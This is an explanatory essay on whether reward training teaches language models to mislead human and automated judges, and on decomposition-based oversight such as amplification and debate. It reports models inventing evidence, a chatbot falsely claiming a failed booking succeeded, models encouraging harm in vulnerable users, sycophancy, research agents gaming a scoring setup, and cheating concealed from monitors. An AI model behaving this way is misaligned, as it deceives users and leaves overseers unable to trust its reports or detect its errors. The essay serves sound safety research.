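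Carelessness doesn't explain the results. The raters used their full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's output, so a few gullible people don't explain the results either.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of the raters' tests, although the model had never seen those tests during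 training. One such program passed only 27% of the APPS tests for its problem. The original model's program passed 58%, but its error was easier to spot because the code was clearer.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more persuasive.

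### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, both reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's response. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

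The policy also lacked the information it needed. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the questions, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. When they repeated the original training, the policy came to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Since it usually could not find the right answer, it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

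They then reran the training with the general reward model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the original Llama 2 could not read such long texts. They also changed the prompts, for example by asking the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from around chance to above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

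In another run, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the full text produced most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they repeated the original training. The new model or the new prompts were therefore enough to stop the decline. The researchers had too little computing power to find out which mattered.

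They did not repeat the human study, so the rerun cannot test the main finding of Wen and colleagues, which was that wrong answers became more convincing, not that accuracy fell. A policy that is right a little over 70% of the time still gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and only human raters could show whether those errors had become harder to spot.

The original researchers defend the flawed reward models as a deliberate design choice in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They say they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

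Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention these limits, although a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. They also point out that an earlier study, which the original researchers cite as a precedent, gave its judges other help, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is right that a judge who can't see the evidence is a realistic problem. But even a hurried rater who has the passage can check a quotation against it, which the reward models could not do. Cutting the policy's input is harder to defend. The main worry about unverifiable outputs is that a capable model has information its judge lacks. In this experiment the policy usually lacked it too, so training could do little to make the policy more accurate. The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary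 RLHF would do.

The study still supports a narrower finding, that learning to exploit a crude proxy can also make a model better at fooling people who have more information than the proxy. The people in the study had the passage, but arguments from a model trained to score well with a reward model that could not see it still fooled them more often than the original model's arguments did.

The programming result is stronger, and rewarding a program for passing two easy tests resembles what a busy reviewer might do. But about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and limiting the policy's output to 384 tokens may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun the experiment. The evidence also comes from ten raters and one small model, and the increase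 in raters' errors was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

### Rewarding what users like

Paid raters are trying to find the right answer, but chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button may only be recording that they liked the reply. Developers still have reason to train on this feedback because it is free and tracks how satisfied their users are.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what such training might teach a model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each rating was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, so the training method did not need comparisons between answers. (Micah Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment.)

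In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is an example, in a language model, of the hidden-error problem that Lang and colleagues describe.

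The other settings involved advice and opinions. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users said they wanted to do these things and rewarded it for supporting them. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme.

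Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still treating other users appropriately.

Some invented approval rates show why training would favour this:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Overall approval |
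|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the vulnerable | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

The chatbot would lose most of its approval if it encouraged everyone, but it gains a percentage point if it encourages only the vulnerable users. A developer watching the overall approval rate would see a small improvement. If the developer also read 50 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none involved a vulnerable user.

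The experiment shows that a model can learn to target people in this way, but not how often this would happen with real users. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write user descriptions implying that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Real people may give less obvious clues. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that their setting for advice on risky actions was unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience.

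Their attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

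### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them to win approval. According to Williams et al., two earlier studies, Perez et al. (2022) and Sharma et al. (2023), showed that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, and provided some evidence that RLHF contributes to this. Sharma et al. also tested whether a model could mislead people, but Wen et al. point out that this test used a prompt telling the model to deceive them. The test therefore showed that the model could mislead people when instructed, but not that training had taught it to do so unprompted.

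A much larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company similarly said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

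OpenAI's checks before release had not prevented this. The model did well on its standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive feedback from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on much the same evidence, including thumbs-up ratings.

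This is the best evidence here that training on approval can go wrong outside the laboratory, but it does not isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and memories of earlier conversations. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining without the user ratings. The problem was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days, but the same process could reward a less obvious fault for much longer.

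Standard sycophancy tests can miss manipulation. When Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models for sycophancy and toxic language, the models often scored no worse than before training, and sometimes better. A model that agrees with most people about as often as before, but encourages a few vulnerable people to harm themselves, could pass a test that measures only average agreement.

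### Whether the model intends to mislead

None of these results requires a model to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Emmons tells Filan that they deliberately made no claims about an agent's mental processes. An agent can learn by trial and error that hiding messages earns a reward, without any idea of what the rater believes.

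A model lies, in the ordinary sense, if it treats a statement as false and makes it anyway. The reading experiment is weak evidence of this, because the policy usually lacked the information to know whether its answer was false, so it was closer to bluffing. The chatbot in the booking experiment came closer to lying, because it had received the error message before it claimed success. But it might have learned that a cheerful confirmation earns approval, without weighing whether the confirmation was true.

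Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of intent by letting their trained models reason privately before replying. Some of the reasoning was consistent with a plan to manipulate the user. More often, the models justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, for example by arguing that encouraging a harmful habit would be good for the user. A model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produces its answer, so neither kind of reasoning establishes whether the models intended to manipulate users.

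Intent matters in practice because some methods of detecting deception depend on it. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used this approach on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a particular trigger. Their probe scored 99.3% at separating good code from bad, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues' version did little better than guessing on programs from a model given ordinary reward training, even after they tried to improve it. This may be because the sleeper agent represented its bad code differently from its good code, while the other model had only learned a style of programming whose errors people tend to miss.

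## Can better labels, penalties or generalisation fix this without splitting the task?

Splitting a task into parts makes extra work for developers and reviewers, so it is only worth doing if it works better than simpler remedies. KL penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy can exploit a judge, but they don't fix the judge's errors. Developers can also correct the judge during training, combine several judges, penalise the cheating they detect, or train a capable model on flawed labels and hope it doesn't copy the flaws.

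### Updating the judge during training

A policy's outputs change as it trains, so a judge that was accurate at the start may become unreliable. Ye and Benton tested whether occasional feedback from an expert too busy to grade every output could keep the judge accurate.

In their method, a language model scores the policy's outputs and the policy trains on those scores. At intervals, the expert reads a sample of new outputs, then critiques and scores each one. The researchers update the scoring model with this feedback and resume training. They tested the method by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Each scoring model was based on the policy model, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

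They updated the scoring model in two main ways. One was to prompt it with a rubric, or marking guide, based on the expert's critiques. The other was fine-tuning, which trained it to write the expert's critiques and scores itself. The table compares both with training directly on the expert's scores, which counts as closing 100% of the performance gap.

| Task | Scoring model | Gap recovered | Expert samples needed |
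|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Original | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | Updated rubrics | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | Original | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Research plans | Updated rubrics | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
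| Research plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to grade a story. Grading 100,000 stories would take about eight years of full-time work, and grading a twentieth as many would take about five months. When experts lack time but not skill, decomposition has to save more of their time than grading fewer stories does.

Written feedback mattered more than scores. Ye and Benton trained one scoring model to predict only the expert's score, using as many samples as their largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought the model's scores back into line with the expert's, but the policy always over-optimised against it again within 200 training steps. A scoring model trained on the written critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

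A critique contains more information than a number. A low score might reflect a flat ending or a confusing plot, and the score alone doesn't show which. However, the scoring model trained on critiques also wrote an assessment before giving its score, while the other scoring model produced a number directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the content of the feedback and how much from reasoning before scoring.

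The scoring model's agreement with the expert was also an imperfect guide to story quality. In later rounds with rubrics, its verdicts were sometimes still positively correlated with the expert's while the stories got worse. Asking the expert about the outputs on which the scoring model was least certain or disagreed most with the expert worked no better than asking about random samples.

These results come from two tasks, with only one or two training runs per method and an AI system as the expert. More fundamentally, the method needs an expert who can judge the outputs. If the expert approves polished errors, each update trains the scoring model to approve them too. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

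### Combining and hardening reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust a high score only when they agree. Reward models that perform similarly on ordinary answers can give unusual ones very different scores, so disagreement may be a sign that the policy has found a weakness in one model.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two ways of combining the scores, both of which Coste and colleagues tested in 2024. One uses the lowest score, and the other lowers the average when the models disagree. Some invented scores show how this works:

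| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Error that fools one model | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Error that fools all three | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A plain average ranks the second answer above the sound one, while the lowest score does not. But all of these rules rank the third answer first, because the models agree on it.

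Adding more models doesn't solve this. If the errors of *k* models each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models cuts the error variance to 62.5% of a single model's, and averaging a thousand cuts it only to about 50%. The remaining half is error that the models share, which the policy can still exploit.

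Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' set-up, where a large reward model defines true quality. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data and found that they did not prevent several real reward hacks. Some of the ensembles combined separately pretrained models, which should have made their errors more varied. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes the remaining failures to weaknesses that all members share, and notes that different models or random starting points don't guarantee different errors.

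A newer experiment ran into the same problem when it used language models as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined verdicts of several models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. The reward was less erratic than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy seemed to have found strategies that worked on all the judges. The researchers compare combining verdicts to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but can't remove a bias the group shares.

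Developers can also make a single reward model harder to fool. Adversarial training searches for text the model overrates and trains the model to score it lower. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used reward models hardened this way to train two Llama policies, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies generally stayed closer to their starting models than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training kept the policies closer still, but the judge showed no significant preference for the results.

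These are encouraging signs, but neither measures correctness. A policy can stay close to its starting model and still write more plausible falsehoods, and a language-model judge may overrate them too. Adversarial training also needs examples already known to be bad, which are hard to find when the flaws are subtle.

### Penalising the cheating that developers catch

When a policy cheats openly, for example by rewriting the tests that grade its code, developers can subtract reward from the outputs they catch or leave those outputs out of training. Either way, undetected cheating still receives its full reward.

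Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and success earns 1 point. Cheating earns 1 point if nobody catches it and loses 1 point if somebody does:

| Behaviour | Chance that a monitor catches it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | – | 0.3 |
| Open cheating | 90% | −0.8 |
| Concealed cheating | 20% | 0.6 |

The penalty makes open cheating a bad strategy, but concealed cheating still earns twice the reward of honest work. In this example, a penalty above 2.5 points would make honest work the better strategy. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts and applies the same penalty to them, the penalty would have to exceed about 3.4 points. If the policy then learns to cheat so discreetly that the monitor catches it only 3% of the time, no penalty is large enough, because the monitor flags honest work more often than cheating.

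Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat in its written reasoning could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating. A monitor that reads the reasoning then detects less of the cheating, and developers lose a useful source of evidence.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, called the available fixes "promising but partial" in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. The host, Rob Wiblin, said in summary that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that no current fix is reliable.

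In its assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has become less common in successive models, and tentatively credits changes to its training tasks. But its audits before release had not revealed such severe misbehaviour, and it says that reducing reward hacking is getting harder.

### How far learned cheating spreads

Concealed cheating matters more if it also changes how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by giving a model information about ways to cheat, then training it on some of the company's real coding tasks. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat and also began to fake agreement with its training aims, cooperate with malicious people and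 attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chat tests, but not in more complex tasks.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked in that study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, but it seems to stop the model from treating it as a reason to misbehave more widely.

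The wider misbehaviour doesn't always appear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic study with open models and programming problems at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the researchers claim only some of the wider misbehaviour, as the title indicates.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested the question more directly. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude, named "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help plan a terrorist attack or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and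 making the grader clearly visible.

This is reassuring for ordinary users, whose requests don't usually look like tests, but less so for oversight, because there the model is always working for a grader. A model with this habit might answer a user's question honestly and then exploit an overseer who asks it to assess another model's work.

Cheating on automatic tests may also differ from misleading people. Astral Codex Ten relays a suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models can hack automatic graders but can only flatter or manipulate graders that apply looser standards. If models treat people as the looser kind of grader, training on human feedback will tend to produce flattery and subtle distortion, which a monitor that looks for models rewriting tests would miss.

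### Relying on generalisation from weak labels

A strong model might give better answers than its supervisor even without better labels. It may have already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the weak supervisor's labels only have to draw that out. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the right answers may also be easier to learn than the mistakes. In 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks in this way.

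Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used AI agents to look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The main task was predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the labels, and one with 4 billion learned from them. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23).

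Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each started from a different broad suggestion, but chose its own experiments and shared results with the others. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

One of the agents' methods corrects the weak labels before the strong model trains on them. It combines the strong model's initial opinion with an estimate of how reliable the weak model is on similar examples. Suppose the weak model says that reply A is better, and on pairs like this it is right 60% of the time, whichever reply is better. The strong model initially gives A only a 20% chance. Bayes' rule then gives

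$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.4}\approx 0.27$$

The strong model therefore trains on a label that favours B, even though the weak model chose A. The method then repeats the calculation, using the newly trained model's predictions. The method reached a PGR of 0.78.

The researchers also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the 0.5-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They found that the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example, if the strong model had given A a 50% chance, the formula would have returned only the weak model's own reliability, 60%.

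The researchers suspect that a better way of asking the model for its opinion might have helped. They also tried only one method at this scale, so the failure doesn't show that the strongest methods would fail too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe another that reached 0.93 and report a best score of 0.97.

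Tests on other small-scale tasks gave mixed results. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 47% in judging code, the latter still twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in code, because it relied on the strong model's initial judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

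These tests are better evidence than the score of 0.97, because on the main task the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the final test. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out which worked, so they needed neither the weak labels nor the strong model's judgement.

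The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they changed the set-up to block them, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, so cheating doesn't explain the reported scores. But it could detect them because people could still understand the agents' methods.

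The agents' search also depended on correct labels, which were needed to compute every PGR score. For an unverifiable task, developers would have to choose a method on tasks they can check and trust it to carry over. The result with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can fail to carry over even between two chat-preference datasets.

High scores on the chat task are also weak evidence that replies are true, because its labels record which reply people preferred. If people reliably prefer fluent but wrong replies, a strong model can learn that preference. A method could then recover nearly all of the performance gap by predicting people's mistakes more accurately.

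## How is breaking a task into parts supposed to make it checkable?

Decomposition relies on the possibility that someone who can't judge a whole output may still be able to answer smaller questions about it, and that those answers may be enough to judge the whole. Unlike better labels or penalties, it is meant to change the question the judge has to answer.

Suppose an AI system writes a 2,000-line code change that lets an online shop's customers pay in instalments, and a programmer has to decide whether it works. That claim splits into ten claims about components, such as billing and refunds. Each of these splits into ten claims about single functions of about 20 lines. The result is a tree with 100 leaves, the parts that somebody judges directly:

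```text
The change works
├─ Billing works
│  ├─ The instalments add up to the full price
│  └─ (9 more functions)
├─ Refunds work
│  ├─ The money goes back to the original card
│  ├─ The refund deadline is correct
│  └─ (8 more functions)
└─ (8 more components with 10 functions each)
```

At six minutes a leaf, checking the whole tree takes ten hours. A change of 2 million lines, split in the same way, would have 100,000 leaves and take one person about five years to check. Three proposals from 2018 are meant to avoid this much human work by having models either do most of the checking or choose which leaf the judge checks.

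### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a person and several copies of a model should answer hard questions together, and that the model should then learn to give the same answers alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller one that would help to answer it.
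2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The person can ask further questions in light of the answer.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to produce the combined answer directly, and the process starts again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions they could answer without it. The model learns those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions with its help, and the process repeats. In the code example, the model would learn to judge single functions, then components, then whole changes. To save the person time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person, with the model's help, also inspects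 the model at intervals during training.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. In one, a fixed rule shuffled 64 items, and the model had to predict where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's place after 32 shuffles, one can find its place after 16, then find where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers at the level below.

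A program written by the researchers split the tasks, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from a good decomposition, but not that people can produce one for a real task. The trained model also answers without the tree and may reach its answers in a completely different way. Skipping the tree makes the model fast but leaves the user with no parts to check.

### Recursive reward modelling

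Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed using decomposition to produce a reward, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used it to produce answers for a model to imitate. People first use ordinary human feedback to train an assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a more capable model, which helps them judge the next one.

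For the code change, assistants might learn to write tests, explain what each function does and look for security holes. A programmer could judge the assistants' work directly, then use it to score the whole change. Leike and colleagues describe training a model to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

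The proposal assumes that judging an output is usually easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because the answer alone doesn't help the judge check it. They argue that asking for an explanation solves this, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But training can make false explanations more convincing, as it did in the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

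The judge also has to assess every aspect of the output that matters. If the assistants check that the code is correct and secure but ignore its speed, training may produce code that is too slow to be useful. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could list what to check while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next model.

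### Recursive debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for the judge to follow a single path through the tree. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The model that the judge decides gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other loses. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie successfully than to refute a lie.

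In the code example, one model has written the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that refunds don't work, and specifically that the deadline function gives the wrong date for purchases made on 31 January. The coding model traces the calculation step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a date library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the shop runs an older version. The judge looks up the version number and declares a winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar code review.

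The judge has checked one fact instead of 100 functions. In the tree for 2 million lines, the path would pass through five splits instead of two, but it would still end at one leaf.

Checking one path through the tree of arguments can be enough because a skilled reviewer attacks the weakest point, so if that point holds, the others probably do too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves are best, even though nobody could examine every possible game. This only works if a debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses, because otherwise the debate could spread through the whole tree.

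Their one reported experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a wrong digit beforehand, but 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Having to commit to a claim therefore made lying harder. The test also favoured honesty because neither player could lie about a pixel.

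### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues also support debate with a theorem about how much time and memory different problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can handle only problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If a model supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

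If two models debate, and the number of turns also grows only polynomially, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation took. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large problem. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose one debater claims that there are 173. It must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of the debater's counts is wrong. Its opponent points to a half with a wrong count, and the first debater must split that half and give counts for each part. After ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether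 it is prime. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred halvings would replace more than 10³⁰ checks.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes mistakes. In the prime-counting example, the opponent needs to know the correct count for each half. A weaker opponent might know that 173 is wrong but not which half contains the error. This makes obfuscated arguments possible, where neither side can locate the flaw. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

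*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can win under different rules. One debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this research, the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself requires.

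However, a person must be able to judge every written step, and the full argument may be too long to write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would reduce this to 2,000, but the honest debater would again have to know which step to dispute.

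The judge's share of the work can be tiny. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made up of simple logical operations. With a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits (ones and zeros): 20 to identify the disputed operation and three for its two inputs and its output. With a billion, the judge reads 33. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs, and it counts the bits the judge reads, not the time a person would need to understand them.

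### What has to be true of the parts

None of these methods works unless the task can be usefully split into parts. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives a reason to doubt that splitting helps. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a large team of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters. Chess analysis seems easy to divide among people, but Kasparov won. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that copies of a model can work one after another, and that a team of copies only has to do a little better than one copy. That is enough to improve the model once, but for the improvement to continue, the team must keep outperforming a single copy as the copies get better.

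The parts must also work together. The billing function might pass an amount in pounds to a refund function that expects pence. Each function is correct on its own, but the shop refunds a hundredth of what it owes. A thorough split would therefore include claims about how functions fit together. But 100 functions form 4,950 pairs, so checking every pair would take far longer than checking every function.

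The judge must also be right about the leaves, the claims on which a debate ends. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They also worry that a debate about a proof thousands of pages long might end with a single inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. The judge must also be able to confirm the facts on which the debate ends. The version number settles the dispute about refunds because the programmer can look it up, whereas a debate about a coin toss the judge never sees could go on forever.

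### How small errors add up

Suppose that the judge is right about each leaf 99% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance of judging all 100 leaves correctly is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the judge approves the change only after approving every leaf, they will reject flawless code 63% of the time. To approve flawless code 90% of the time, they would have to judge 99.9% of the leaves correctly.

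Asking several people to judge each leaf helps a great deal, provided that they make different mistakes:

| Who judges each leaf | How errors arise | Chance that all 100 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | Independently | 37% |
| Majority of three | Independently | 97% |
| Majority of three | Half of each judge's errors are common to all judges | 60% |
| Majority of any number | Half of each judge's errors are common to all judges | At most 61% |
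| One judge | All ten leaves of a component go wrong together | 90% |

If three judges make independent errors, two of them will rarely make the same mistake, so tripling the work removes most of the risk. Extra judges don't remove the errors that all of them share, as with ensembles of reward models. Correlation between leaves, by contrast, increases the share of reviews without errors. If a judge who misunderstands the refund system gets all ten refund functions wrong, the errors are concentrated in fewer reviews.

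A better argument can also reduce the risk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on prover-estimator debate, recommend being suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. For example, if several tests cover the same behaviour, one mistaken verdict need not determine whether the judge approves the code.

These figures hold only if errors are accidental. If one function contains an accidental bug, the judge approves that function 1% of the time and the whole change less than 0.4% of the time. But training rewards bugs that the judge misses. If the judge always overlooks a certain kind of date error, a change containing it passes 37% of the time, as often as flawless code does.

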